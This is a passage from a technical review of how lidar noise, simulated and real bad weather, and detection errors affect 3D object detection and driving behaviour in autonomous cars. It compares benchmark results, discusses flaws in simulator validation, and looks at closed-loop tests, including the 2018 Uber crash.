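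Dong and colleagues found no clear difference in robustness between voxel-based and point-based detectors. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, from October 2026, supports this on KITTI. Under a mixture of six corruptions at level 4 of 5, car AP fell by 19.4 points for the voxel-based SECOND and by 19.6 for the point-based PointRCNN. On the ONCE driving dataset, SECOND lost a larger share of its clean car AP than PointRCNN (48% against 43%), but its AP under corruption was still 11 points higher.

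### Why clean accuracy does not settle the ranking

Clean accuracy is a reasonable first guide to accuracy under corruption. In the KITTI-C results, detectors with higher clean AP generally had higher average AP under corruption. Kong and colleagues found a similar link between clean accuracy and corruption error, but the more accurate networks did not keep a larger share of their clean scores under corruption, and sometimes kept a smaller one.

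Clean accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a detector handles a particular kind of noise, because detectors differ more in how much accuracy they lose to the noise than in their accuracy on clean data. The table shows the gap between the best and worst of the six lidar-only detectors on KITTI-C.

| Condition | Best car AP | Worst car AP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.4% | 78.4% | 6.0 |
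| Gaussian noise | 74.7% | 59.1% | 15.5 |
| Snow | 52.4% | 27.1% | 25.2 |
| Crosstalk | 82.3% | 46.5% | 35.9 |

Of the six detectors, PointPillars had the lowest score on clean data but the highest under Gaussian noise, almost 10 points ahead of the next detector. It lost 3.7 points, while the others lost 17 to 22. This may be because its cells are full-height columns, so vertical noise can't move a point into a different cell. Under crosstalk, PointPillars scored 24 points more than the point-based 3DSSD, which had been 1.6 points ahead on clean data.

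In segmentation, too, a network's clean score did not reliably predict its corruption error. On nuScenes, MinkowskiNet had the lowest corruption error of the seven networks but only the fifth-best clean score. On SemanticKITTI, KPConv and FRNet tied for the lowest corruption error, although FRNet had the highest clean score of the nine networks and KPConv the second lowest. An engineer choosing a detector therefore needs its scores for the errors that the chosen sensor makes.

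### Training on corrupted data

Developers can also make a detector more robust by training it on noisy scans. For the October 2026 study, the researchers added a corrupted copy of every scan to the training data. Each copy had one of six corruptions: missing points, extra points, Gaussian noise on the coordinates, background clutter, rain or snow.

The researchers ran seven existing detectors on the clean and corrupted versions of each scan and measured how much the corruption changed the detections. They then trained new detectors on all the scans, starting with the scans that the corruption affected least. They also made the networks smaller and faster. For comparison, they retrained the full-size detectors on an equal mix of clean and corrupted scans. The table gives AP for KITTI cars at moderate difficulty.

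| Detector | Version | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | Original | 80.65% | 61.03% |
| PointRCNN | Full size, retrained on the mix | 80.01% | 64.73% |
| PointRCNN | Smaller, with ordered training | 80.04% | 64.35% |
| SECOND | Original | 81.61% | 62.17% |
| SECOND | Full size, retrained on the mix | 78.02% | 67.84% |
| SECOND | Smaller, with ordered training | 79.05% | 67.10% |

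The new method raised AP under corruption by 3.3 points for PointRCNN and 4.9 for SECOND. Plain retraining did slightly better, so the accuracy gain doesn't depend on the rest of the method. The smaller networks' main advantage is efficiency. PointRCNN's processing time on KITTI fell from 48.0 to 38.5 milliseconds per scan, and its peak memory use fell by more than half.

Ordering the scans may still help. In a separate test with the full-size PointRCNN, AP under corruption was 67.12% with ordered scans and 64.86% with random order. The gains over the original detectors are less certain because the original scores come from published network weights, so other differences between the training runs could account for part of the change.

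The benefits were uneven. SECOND's AP for KITTI pedestrians rose by only 0.8 points under corruption, while its clean AP fell from 51.15% to 45.01%. PointRCNN's AP for corrupted pedestrians on ONCE, already very low, fell slightly. For ONCE cars under corruption, PointRCNN gained 15.0 points within 30 m, 6.6 points between 30 and 50 m, and 0.02 points beyond that. Training can't restore points that the sensor never recorded, and distant objects produce few points even without corruption.

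These gains were also measured on corruptions that matched those used in training. The same software produced both sets, with the same six types at the same level. The results therefore show that a detector can learn to handle these six patterns in new scans, but not that it would handle a different level, another simulator or real snow. A network can learn patterns specific to a simulator. For example, the fog model described earlier never adds a false point where the clear scan had no return, so training with it doesn't prepare a detector for such points.

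The March 2026 study allows a rough estimate of how much it helps to know the corruption in advance. It tested its detector both with and without restricted views in training:

| Lidar field of view | mAP after clean training | mAP after training with restricted views |
|---|---|---|
| 180° | 36.9% | 49.6% |
| 120° | 29.6% | 45.2% |

RoboDistill had a similar advantage on KITTI-C. Its developers pretrained its image network on driving images altered with the same types of corruption as the benchmark. This raised car AP in simulated rain from 56.8% to 86.8%. Under three corruptions that affect only the lidar, the same pretraining added 0.6 to 1.5 points. Most of the 30-point gain in rain probably came from training on corrupted images rather than on more driving scenes.

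In 2023, Dong and colleagues found that several existing data augmentation methods hardly improved robustness. The newer gains come from training on the same kinds of corruption as the test, so they don't contradict that result. A stricter experiment would train on five corruption types and test on the sixth, or use different software for the test.

### Removing noise before detection

Another approach is to delete false points before they reach the detector. Simple filters remove points with too few neighbours, since a single snowflake often produces an isolated point. Heinzler, Piewak and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-based Lidar Point Cloud De-Noising in Adverse Weather*, explain that these filters can also remove real points, which become isolated with distance. Their lidar image has 1,800 columns per rotation, or one every 0.2°, so neighbouring points on a surface facing the sensor are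 about 7 cm apart at 20 m and 35 cm apart at 100 m. A filter that requires neighbours within 20 cm could therefore keep a pedestrian at 20 m but delete one at 100 m.

A filter that removes points with too few neighbours can widen its search radius with distance, but it will still delete some distant objects that return only one or two points. Fog often produces dense clusters of false points near the sensor, which the filter keeps because they have enough neighbours.

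Heinzler and colleagues instead trained a neural network to classify each point as fog, rain or valid. They recorded static road scenes in a climate chamber, first in clear air and then in fog and rain. Software labelled a point as valid if its distance was within 35 cm of a clear-air measurement in the same direction. On clear recordings, this procedure mislabelled about 0.4% of points. The trained network outperformed the geometric filters at classifying individual points, but a filter can classify nearly every point correctly and still delete the few that belong to a distant pedestrian.

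The ghost filter from Ikeda and colleagues, described earlier, reduced false detections of pedestrians but ran too slowly for use on the road.

RoboDistill suppresses noise inside the network instead. One module combines image features with lidar depth, separates coarse structure from fine detail and gives less weight to detail that looks like noise. Adding this module raised car AP on KITTI-C from 82.3% to 84.0% in snow and from 82.4% to 84.0% in fog. The frame rate fell from 3.6 to 3.4 frames per second, which adds about 16 milliseconds per frame.

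### Adding cameras

Cameras can help a detector when the lidar data are poor, but how much they help depends on the type of lidar error. The table compares the lidar-only and lidar-camera versions of RoboDistill on nuScenes-C, with clean camera images in every test.

| Lidar corruption | Lidar only, mAP | Lidar and cameras, mAP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 70.5% | 5.4 |
| Random loss of points | 63.8% | 70.2% | 6.4 |
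| Crosstalk | 63.1% | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 59.8% | 59.9% | 0.1 |
| Narrower field of view | 47.3% | 47.3% | 0.0 |
| Error in motion correction | 50.2% | 48.3% | −1.9 |

Adding cameras raised the detection score by about 6 points when some lidar points were missing at random or a few were moved far away. Cameras added almost nothing under Gaussian noise, even though the images were clean. This may be because the detector uses lidar to place image features in 3D, so noisy distances also misplace the camera information.

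RoboDistill's image processing is also slow. Its large image network and related modules cut detection speed from 10.8 to 3.0 frames per second on a data-centre graphics card, while the nuScenes lidar produces 20 scans per second. With a smaller image network, RoboDistill ran at 5.8 frames per second, and its mAP stayed within 1.6 points of the full version's under every corruption tested.

Combining sensors can also make a detector too dependent on one of them. When Zhang and colleagues removed all the lidar data, BEVFusion's mAP fell from 66.9% to zero, although its cameras still worked. A camera-only detector in the same study scored 32.6%. In simulated snow that affected both sensors, BEVFusion scored higher than the lidar-only CenterPoint at the mildest level (59.4% versus 54.7%) but lower at level 4 (7.0% versus 11.9%).

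Randomly removing one sensor during training helped BEVFusion only a little. It scored 12.1% mAP without lidar, and its mAP on clean data dropped from 66.9% to 56.1%. Zhang and colleagues got better results by adding an image pathway that doesn't use lidar and training it first. The modified detector scored 32.8% without lidar and 68.3% on clean data. The change added 1.2 million parameters to BEVFusion's 40.8 million and increased processing time by 0.05 milliseconds, but it requires a longer, three-stage training process.

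Weather usually affects cameras as well as lidar, so a test that corrupts only the lidar data can overstate the benefit of cameras. In the March 2026 study, BEVFusion scored 64.8% with heavy snow in the lidar data alone and 56.4% with heavy snow in the camera images too.

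## Checking simulated noise against real sensor data

Tests with simulated noise predict performance on the road only if the simulation is realistic. A tester can compare simulated scans with real ones in three ways:

1. **Sensor data:** compare the number of points on each object, the measured distances and the brightness values.
2. **Detection scores:** run the same detector on both sets of scans and compare its AP.
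3. **Individual errors:** check whether the detector misses the same objects in both sets.

Some developers check their simulators much less thoroughly. Mohamed and Huang checked their fog simulator by inspecting a sample frame from the Waymo dataset. Nearby structures remained visible, distant ones faded and false points appeared, as they should in fog. But a frame can look right even when it contains several times too many false points.

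### Comparing points, distances and brightness

Simple simulators assume that every beam that hits a surface produces an echo. In *LiDARsim*, Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues found that real scans usually contain about 10% fewer points than this assumption predicts, and that the shortfall is much larger on some vehicles. They trained a neural network to predict which simulated points to delete.

NVIDIA tested its own simulator, DRIVE Sim, against a real rotating lidar aimed at flat panels up to about 100 m away. One measure was the hit ratio, the number of points recorded on a panel divided by the number expected from the sensor's firing pattern.

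| Panel | Measure | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% reflective, 101 m | Hit ratio | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 5% reflective, 101 m | Scatter in distance | 8 mm | 9 mm |
| 84% reflective, 22 m | Mean brightness (0 to 1) | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 84% reflective, 101 m | Mean brightness (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 84% reflective, 103 m, behind plexiglass | Hit ratio | 0.46 | 0.78 |

The simulated and real brightness values agree at 101 m but differ by a factor of more than two at 22 m, so a tester needs to compare them at several distances. NVIDIA attributes the brightness differences partly to the panels and the real sensor. It attributes the difference between simulated and real data behind plexiglass mainly to reflected sunlight, which the simulator left out.

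The distance check also could not have detected a constant offset in the simulated or real distances, because NVIDIA did not know the exact distance to each panel and compared only the scatter around each average. Such an offset matters because it doesn't average out over the points on an object.

### Why similar scans can give different detections

Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*, compared real and simulated scans of the same events. They recorded driverless race cars on a track in Las Vegas, then used the cars' GPS positions to replay the runs in a simulator. Labelled cars averaged 219 points in the real scans and 251 in the simulated ones. The table shows the mean average precision (AP) of the PointRCNN detector over five training runs.

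| Training scans | Tested on real scans | Tested on simulated scans |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 51.96% | 62.53% |
| Simulated | 38.23% | 96.82% |

The detector trained on real scans scored 10.6 points higher on simulated scans than on real ones, so a simulated test would have overstated its performance. Some of this gap may come from the labels. Software labelled the real scans, and at least one box was about 0.8 m out of place. For a car 4.88 m long, that error alone reduces the IoU of a perfect detection to 0.72, just above the threshold of 0.7.

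Huch and colleagues made the number of simulated points more realistic by deleting 20% of them, but the retrained detector scored slightly lower on real scans. Adding 2 cm of range noise, which leaves the number of points unchanged, raised the score on real scans from 38.23% to 41.61%.

Similar AP scores don't guarantee similar errors either, because the detector may miss different cars in the real and simulated scans. *Towards Zero Domain Gap* (Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures detection agreement, which treats the detector's boxes from the real scan as correct and scores its boxes from the simulated scan against them. A score of 1 means the two sets match.

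Researchers rebuilt twenty 20-second highway drives in a simulator, with every vehicle in its recorded position, and then changed one aspect of the simulation at a time.

| Simulation | Difference in AP from real scans | Detection agreement (AP) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 4.7 points | 0.77 |
| Without points that have no real counterpart | 3.5 points | 0.75 |
| Without those points, and with distances corrected | 0.9 points | 0.93 |
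| Basic version without blur from moving vehicles | 20 points | 0.49 |

Deleting the extra points brought the overall score closer to the real one but made the individual detections match slightly less well. The corrections in the second and third rows used the real scans, so they help diagnose a simulator but can't improve one when no real scan exists.

### Real and simulated weather in S2R-Bench

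Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared common methods of simulating corrupted sensor data with real bad weather in *S2R-Bench*. They drove about 700 km around Beijing between December 2023 and January 2024 with an 80-beam lidar, a camera and two radars. The benchmark contains 10,117 labelled frames, including simulated ones. The real frames include 2,206 in light snow, 1,198 in moderate snow and 1,604 in fog.

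The researchers trained PointPillars on clean scans, then tested it on the real bad-weather scans and on clean scans altered with three sets of simulation tools. The table gives the model's lidar-only AP for cars at medium difficulty.

| Condition | Real | Dong and colleagues' tools | MultiCorrupt | Robo3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 54.05% | 25.59% | 33.20% | 15.09% |
| Moderate snow | 58.23% | 22.74% | 33.20% | 18.58% |
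| Fog | 37.63% | 24.42% | 24.42% | 24.42% |
| Strong light | 31.07% | 24.59% | 33.20% | 33.20% |
| Tunnel | 67.39% | 34.37% | 33.92% | 33.20% |
| Misaligned sensors | 40.19% | 3.72% | 6.78% | 5.23% |

Wang and colleagues call a simulation good if its score is within 30% of the real one. In light snow, the closest simulation is MultiCorrupt, which scores 33.20 against a real score of 54.05, or 39% too low. In fog, the simulated score is 35% too low. Only the strong-light simulations are within 30%.

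Taken at face value, these results suggest that simulated snow does far more harm than real snow. But the real and simulated scans show different scenes. Let A be the clean scenes to which the tools added snow, and B the scenes recorded in real snow. The measured gap then has two parts:

AP_sim(A) − AP_real(B) = [AP_sim(A) − AP_real(A)] + [AP_real(A) − AP_real(B)]

The first bracket is the simulation error, and the second is the difference in difficulty between the scenes. Nobody can separate them without AP_real(A), the score the detector would have had if real snow had fallen on the clean scenes.

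The difference in difficulty appears to be large. The detector scored higher in moderate snow than in light snow, and higher still in tunnels, a pattern that is hard to explain by the weather. Wang and colleagues give no score for clean scans, but it may be 33.20%, a figure that appears five times. Two of those are under strong light, which a simulator could imitate by changing only the camera images and leaving the lidar scans clean.

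The results of a camera-only detector in the same study support this interpretation. The detector scored 38.78% in all six Robo3D conditions, and Robo3D's corruptions change only lidar data, so the detector's images were probably unaltered.

If 33.20% is the clean score, MultiCorrupt's "snow" left the lidar data unchanged, and the clean scenes were at least 21 points harder than the scenes with real light snow. That difference would account for at least 21 points of the 28-point gap between real light snow and the snow simulated with Dong and colleagues' tools. The simulation would then exaggerate the harm by at most 8 points.

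Under strong light, MultiCorrupt's score is within 7% of the real one, so it meets the 30% criterion for a good simulation even if it left the lidar data unchanged. Comparing each score with a clean score from the same scenes would reveal such cases.

Other repeated scores also raise doubts. The three identical fog scores are probably one result, because Wang and colleagues say they used Robo3D's fog method throughout. In another table, a detector trained on simulated scans also scores 24.42% in real fog. Wang and colleagues treat the exact match as evidence that the simulation is realistic. But that table also has five scores under Robo3D that are identical to those shown above for the tools from Dong and colleagues. The training data differed, so a copying error seems more likely than a coincidence.

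### Rankings in simulated and real fog

A simulator could get the absolute scores wrong and still rank detectors correctly. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) partly tested this in *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather*. They trained detectors on clear KITTI scans and tested them in KITTI-C's simulated fog and on 442 real fog samples from DENSE. DENSE, also known as Seeing Through Fog, was recorded over more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe and covers visibilities of 20 to 100 m. The table gives AP for cars at moderate difficulty.

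| Detector | Sensors | Simulated fog (KITTI-C) | Real fog (DENSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | Lidar | 79.47% | 13.75% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 74.10% | 30.46% |
| DiffFusion | Lidar and camera | 73.37% | 31.89% |
| PointRCNN | Lidar | 72.14% | 28.60% |
| Part-A² | Lidar | 71.61% | 21.30% |
| PointPillars | Lidar | 64.28% | 23.94% |
| Focals Conv-F | Lidar and camera | 44.55% | 4.25% |

PV-RCNN ranked first in simulated fog but second to last in real fog, while the order of the others changed much less. DiffFusion, He and colleagues' new method, restores weather-damaged images and fills in missing lidar points. It beat Focals Conv-F, the detector it builds on, by 29 points in simulated fog and 28 in real fog, but it led SECOND, a lidar-only detector, by only 1.4 points in real fog.

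The lower scores on DENSE are weak evidence about the fog simulator. He et al. attribute them to the difference between synthetic and real fog, but DENSE also differs from KITTI-C in location, vehicles and sensor. The paper reports no scores for clear DENSE scans, on which PV-RCNN might do just as badly. The lower scores are still a clear reason not to choose a detector by its KITTI-C score alone.

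### Training on simulated snow

Another way to judge a simulator is to train a detector on its output and test the detector in real weather. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (Anand, Lohani and colleagues, 2026) did this for snow. The ReaLiTy simulator uses physics to move, add and delete points and a neural network to adjust their brightness. LADS is a collection of existing driving scans that ReaLiTy has converted to snow or rain.

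The researchers trained PV-RCNN on 4,000 scans at a time and tested it on real snow scans from the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset (CADC). The table shows AP at the stricter of their two IoU thresholds.

| Training scans | Car | Pedestrian | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear KITTI | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| KITTI with simulated snow | 28.4% | 25.8% | 27.4% |
| Half clear KITTI, half real snow | 32.6% | 27.4% | 30.1% |
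| Half simulated snow, half real snow | 39.5% | 34.9% | 37.8% |
| Real snow (CADC) | 47.9% | 41.6% | 44.3% |

Car AP was 6.8% after training on clear scans, 28.4% after training on simulated snow and 47.9% after training on real snow. Simulated snow therefore closed about half of the gap (53%) and left almost 20 points. The result was similar with nuScenes, where simulated snow raised car AP from 5.9% to 26.4%. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the same team, describes detectors trained on its simulated data as performing comparably to those trained on real data, but the car scores above don't support that description.

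Besides snow, KITTI and CADC also differ in country and sensor, so a detector trained on clear KITTI scans might score poorly on clear CADC scans too. No detector was trained on clear scans from CADC's own sensor for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 41-point gap comes from snow. Some of the improvement may also come from the brightness adjustment, if it made KITTI scans resemble the output of CADC's sensor.

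Hahner and colleagues used a better control for fog. They added simulated fog to clear training scans from DENSE and tested on real fog scans from the same dataset, so the improvement they found can't come from adapting to a new dataset. But simulated noise that improves training may not make an accurate test. For example, training on simulated snow can make a detector ignore false points even if the simulation produces the wrong number of them.

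### What a paired test would need

To isolate the simulator's error, a tester needs real and simulated bad weather in the same scene. For fog, the procedure would be:

1. Park several vehicles, scan them repeatedly in clear air and label them.
2. Add real fog without moving the sensor or the vehicles, and measure its density.
3. Apply the simulator to a clear scan, using the measured density.
4. Run the same detector on the real and simulated fog scans, then compare the points, AP and missed objects.
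5. Compare pairs of clear scans in the same way, to find out how much the results vary without any change in the weather.

The labels stay valid because nothing has moved. The tester can calculate the fog's density from the echo of a parked car. If r is the share of the clear-air echo that remains and R is the car's distance, the lidar equation gives r = exp(−2αR), so:

α = −ln(r) / (2R)

If fog reduces the echo from a car 15 m away to 40% of its clear-air strength, the attenuation coefficient α is −ln(0.4)/30 = 0.031 per metre, since the light travels 30 m there and back. This corresponds to a visibility of about 98 m. The coefficient is an average along the beam, so patchy fog needs a separate value for each direction.

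Ikeda and colleagues made suitable recordings for the real part of their Fog-FWL dataset. Before turning on the fog machine, they recorded about 100 clear frames of each arrangement of vehicles, so every foggy frame has a clear reference. The dataset has 10,719 labelled 3D boxes, but they come from only eight scenes, all with nearby vehicles. The team has not yet published detection results but plans to include them in a later version of the paper.

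Fog chambers offer more control. The climate-chamber recordings that Heinzler and colleagues used to train their point filter include the same scenes with and without fog. According to He and colleagues, the DENSE dataset also includes 1,500 labelled samples from a fog chamber. But chambers are too short to test detection at 100 m, and the droplets in artificial fog may differ in size from those in natural fog.

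Matching clear and snowy recordings are harder to get in moving traffic and natural snowfall, because no one can repeat a drive with only the weather changed. Manivasagam and colleagues rebuilt highway drives in a simulator as "digital twins". A tester could do the same with a snowy drive, add simulated snow and compare the result with the original recording. Any mismatch could come from the rebuilt vehicles as well as the simulated snow, so the tester would also need a twin of a clear-weather drive to measure the vehicle errors.

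### When simulation overstates or understates harm

Simulated noise can overstate harm when it represents a different fault from the real one, as in S2R-Bench's misalignment results. The real scans came from bumpy roads, where the lidar and camera data no longer lined up. This mismatch doesn't affect a lidar-only detector, particularly as annotators drew the boxes around the lidar points. The simulation instead shifted and rotated the point cloud.

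With the tools from Dong and colleagues, average precision (AP) fell to 3.72%, but it was 23.60% when the benchmark compared boxes from above, ignoring their height. The detector apparently still found many of the cars but placed them at heights that no longer matched the labels. Testers also overstate the harm if they present noise far above a sensor's rating as normal operation.

When a simulation leaves out real road conditions, it tends to understate how much noise harms detection. DRIVE Sim omitted reflected sunlight and kept far too many points behind plexiglass. A model that assumes uniform fog can keep every point on a nearby car, even when a dense patch of real fog would hide it. Wang and colleagues note that existing benchmarks also omit snow and ice on the sensor, as well as snow-covered cars, whose shapes may differ from those in the detector's training data.

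Distance adds to the problem. In the race-car scans, Huch and colleagues could still recognise the shape of a car 67 to 100 m away in the combined simulated points, even after adding 2 cm of range noise, but in the real data the shape had almost disappeared.

Simulation is still the cheapest way to look for weaknesses, and it lets a tester change one error at a time on thousands of labelled scans. Focals Conv-F was the weakest of the seven detectors in KITTI-C's simulated fog, and it was also the weakest in real fog. Good results in simulation are less reliable. PV-RCNN, for example, ranked first in simulation but not on real data. A tester with a limited budget for real recordings can use simulation to decide which conditions to record first, but should also record some in which the detector did well in simulation.

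## Testing whether detection errors change how the car drives

The tests described so far score a detector's boxes, but the rest of the driving software may ignore a brief error in them or turn a small one into a wrong decision. To find out which, engineers use a closed-loop test, in which the software's output steers the car and so affects what the sensors measure next.

### From a wrong box to the brakes

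After detection, a tracker links boxes from successive scans that seem to belong to the same object and estimates the object's speed. A prediction module uses this history to forecast where the object will go. A planner then chooses a path and speed that avoid the forecast positions, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking.

Each stage can absorb an error or make it worse. Most trackers can carry an object through one missed scan by assuming it keeps moving at the same speed. A misplaced box can be harder to handle, because at 10 scans per second, a jump of 10 cm between two scans looks like a speed of 1 m/s. Smoothing over several scans hides such jumps but also delays the response to real changes.

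In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the lidar first detected the pedestrian 5.2 seconds before impact, as an unknown object. The software then reclassified the object as a vehicle, switched several times between "unknown" and "vehicle", and briefly classified it as a bicycle.

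Each time the software changed the object's class, it discarded the object's tracking history. Without that history, it predicted the object would stay where it was, outside the car's path. When the class stayed the same for a moment, it predicted the object would travel along the next lane. It did not predict that the object would cross in front of the car.

At 45 miles per hour, the car was about 105 m away when the lidar first detected the pedestrian. It could have stopped in about 42 m within the software's limits on braking. The software delayed emergency braking for one second to check for false alarms, and the car travels 20 m in that time. The system reported no sensor failure, so the crash is not evidence about lidar noise. But for most of the five seconds before the crash, the detector would have passed a test that checked only whether it had found something.

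### One missed scan or ten

Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, and its lidar scans ten times a second. The car moves 1.4 m between scans. A pedestrian steps into its lane from behind a parked van, so the tracker has no history to fall back on. If the detector first finds the pedestrian at distance R, the constant braking needed to stop in time is:

a = v² / (2(R − vt))

Here v is the car's speed and t is the delay between sensing and braking. The formula simplifies one from Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*. They use a delay of 0.3 seconds and treat braking up to 2 m/s² as comfortable, braking above 6 m/s² as an emergency, and 10 m/s² as the physical limit.

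| Distance when the pedestrian appears | No missed scans | One missed scan | Ten missed scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 1.7 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² | 2.3 m/s² |
| 40 m | 2.7 m/s² | 2.8 m/s² | 4.4 m/s² |
| 30 m | 3.7 m/s² | 3.9 m/s² | 8.1 m/s² |
| 20 m | 6.1 m/s² | 6.7 m/s² | Cannot stop |

One missed scan raises the required braking by no more than a tenth. Ten missed scans make little difference if the pedestrian is 60 m away when they begin, but if the pedestrian is 20 m away, the car gets within 6 m before the scans resume and hits the pedestrian at about 45 km/h even under maximum braking.

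The average detection rate doesn't show whether misses are scattered or consecutive. If a pedestrian is in view for 50 scans over five seconds and the detector misses ten, the rate is 80% whichever ten it misses. A tracker can bridge ten single misses spread evenly over that time, but ten in a row can cause a collision, depending on when they start.

Misses just after an object appears can be especially harmful, because later stages need several of the object's positions before they can respond. In simulations by Pham and colleagues, Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, made its first prediction for a vehicle only after seven or eight scans.

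An object's position relative to the car's path also affects whether missing it changes how the car drives. Kaul and colleagues calculated how hard the test car would need to brake for every car that three detection systems missed on nuScenes. About 90% of the misses that called for hard braking involved cars outside the test car's path, typically more than 20 m to the side. The researchers checked whether a collision was physically possible but ignored lanes, so they included many cars that posed no threat.

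False detections also do more harm the longer they last. In one nuScenes scene, a lidar-based system tracked a non-existent object about 20 m ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The braking required never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but it added up to a speed loss of 26 km/h. AP doesn't capture this effect because it ignores timing.

Such calculations can rank errors before anyone runs a driving test. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) combines the standard nuScenes score with a measure of how fully predicted boxes cover real objects, as seen from the car, and reports that the combined score correlated strongly with collision rate in closed-loop simulation. Kaul and colleagues found that 65 to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for concern, but they warn that their measures do not replace closed-loop tests.

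### How 2 cm errors affect detection and prediction

Pham and colleagues tested how far small lidar errors propagate through the software. They applied SORBET's disturbances, including shifts of at most 2 cm per point, to 3,769 KITTI scans and ran five trained detectors on the disturbed scans. The table shows the percentage change in the number of objects detected, relative to clean scans.

| Disturbance | PointPillars | PointRCNN | Voxel R-CNN | TED | Apollo 5.5 |
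|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise, whole scan | 9.6% | 17.5% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| Gaussian noise, whole scan | 6.1% | 13.9% | 6.4% | 3.0% | 6.4% |
| Uniform noise in one direction, objects only | 3.4% | 11.7% | 4.2% | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| 60% of each object's points removed | 20.8% | 23.5% | 15.0% | 9.8% | 20.1% |

Shifts within a working sensor's normal error changed up to 17.5% of detections. TED, the newest of the five detectors, changed least, but it and Voxel R-CNN detect only cars, which are easier to detect than pedestrians. Some of the changes would not affect driving. For example, a car box whose IoU drops from 0.71 to 0.69 counts as lost, but the tracker would still receive it.

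Apollo's figures need particular care because its output can vary between runs on the same scan. When uniform noise was applied only to objects, 13.0% of Apollo's boxes moved by more than 10 cm, while the detections from PointPillars, Voxel R-CNN and TED did not change. Applying uniform noise to the whole scan raised Apollo's figure only slightly, to 15.6%, so most of the movement may be unrelated to the noise.

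Pham and colleagues then took the position errors of Apollo's detector and added them to the true positions of road users in 150 nuScenes scenes. Trajectron++, a widely used prediction network, forecast the road users' paths one second ahead from these altered positions. Typical errors did little harm to the forecasts. When every position was shifted by the same offset, the predicted path shifted by about that offset. When only every third position was shifted, the end of the path moved by up to 2.5 times the offset in the worst 1% of cases, because an object that jumps sideways and back appears to change speed.

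Replacing an object's position once with its position from the previous frame had a much larger effect. It moved the predicted path by an average of 1.8 m in one horizontal direction and 1.0 m in the other. In the worst 1% of cases, the shifts were 7.3 m and 6.4 m. However, labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart, so a car driving at 10 m/s would appear 5 m behind its true position. At ten scans per second, it would be only 1 m behind. The result suggests that outdated positions are worse than slightly wrong ones, but it probably overstates the effect of one missed scan.

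In the last test, Pham and colleagues ran Apollo in a driving simulator. They switched off its detector and gave its prediction module the true position of one vehicle plus a chosen error. This vehicle drove beside the test car in a parallel lane for ten seconds. Pham and colleagues repeated each condition 20 times.

Offsets of a few centimetres moved the predicted path by several metres along the road, but larger errors did not always have larger effects. An offset of 6 cm in one direction and 2 cm in the other, applied to every scan, moved the end of the path by 21.8 m, while an offset of 5.9 m and 3.2 m moved it by only 0.4 m.

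Sensor error alone can't easily explain that pattern. Differences in timing between runs might, since Pham and colleagues describe the simulator as unstable and discarded runs that did not fit the most common sequence of events. They don't report how much the predictions varied across the 20 runs without added error. They also note that a changed prediction may not cause a harmful manoeuvre, because Apollo updates its predictions and plans frequently. The simulation therefore shows that Apollo's predictions can vary widely, but it is weak evidence that 2 cm of lidar noise makes a car drive badly.

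### Adding noise to a moving car's lidar

A study from July 2026 tested lidar corruptions on a real car. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a Volkswagen Passat with three roof-mounted lidars. They took most of their 31 lidar corruptions from the tools of Dong and colleagues and from MultiCorrupt, reduced them all to three severity levels, and tested them in three stages:

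1. They corrupted a recording of 640 point clouds, made over 128 seconds of normal driving, and measured the retention rate.
2. They replayed recorded data on the car's own computer to measure how long each corruption took. Eleven of the 31 needed more than 200 milliseconds for a point cloud at some level, which was too slow for live use. One snow simulation took about 36 seconds.
3. They applied the other 20 to the live lidar data while the car drove itself at 20 km/h along a street with parked cars. The software received only the corrupted points.

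The road tests started each corruption at its highest level and moved to a lower one only if the car failed. The table shows 11 of the 20 corruptions. Retention and added delay are averages over the three levels, and "understeer" means the car drifted wide in a bend.

| Corruption | Detections retained | Added delay | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower field of view | 38.0% | 1 ms | Pass | Collision | Collision |
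| Random thinning (MultiCorrupt) | 73.9% | 1 ms | Not run | Not run | Pass |
| Beam loss | 75.1% | 1 ms | Pass | Collision | Collision |
| Fog, simplified model | 77.1% | 2 ms | Collision | Collision | Collision |
| Gaussian noise | 88.3% | 7 ms | Pass | Left the road | Collision |
| Crosstalk | 91.9% | 1 ms | Pass | Understeer | Collision |
| Uniform noise | 94.4% | 3 ms | Not run | Pass | Collision |
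| Patches cut out | 94.4% | 114 ms | Not run | Not run | Pass |
| Impulse noise | 96.5% | 1 ms | Collision | Understeer | Collision |
| Random thinning (Dong and colleagues) | 96.7% | 2 ms | Pass | Collision | Collision |
| Uniform noise on objects only | 97.0% | 115 ms | Collision | Collision | Collision |

The share of detections the software kept poorly predicted whether the car would pass. With impulse noise, the software kept 96.5% of its detections on average, but the car failed at every level. The software kept only 73.9% with MultiCorrupt's thinning, yet the car passed even at the highest level, where the software kept 64.7%. The car passed at the highest level for four of the 20 corruptions and failed at every level for six.

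Across all the lidar runs, lost detections and failures had a rank correlation of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.61), where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Errors in box position had a correlation of 0.19 with failures, and the confidence interval included zero.

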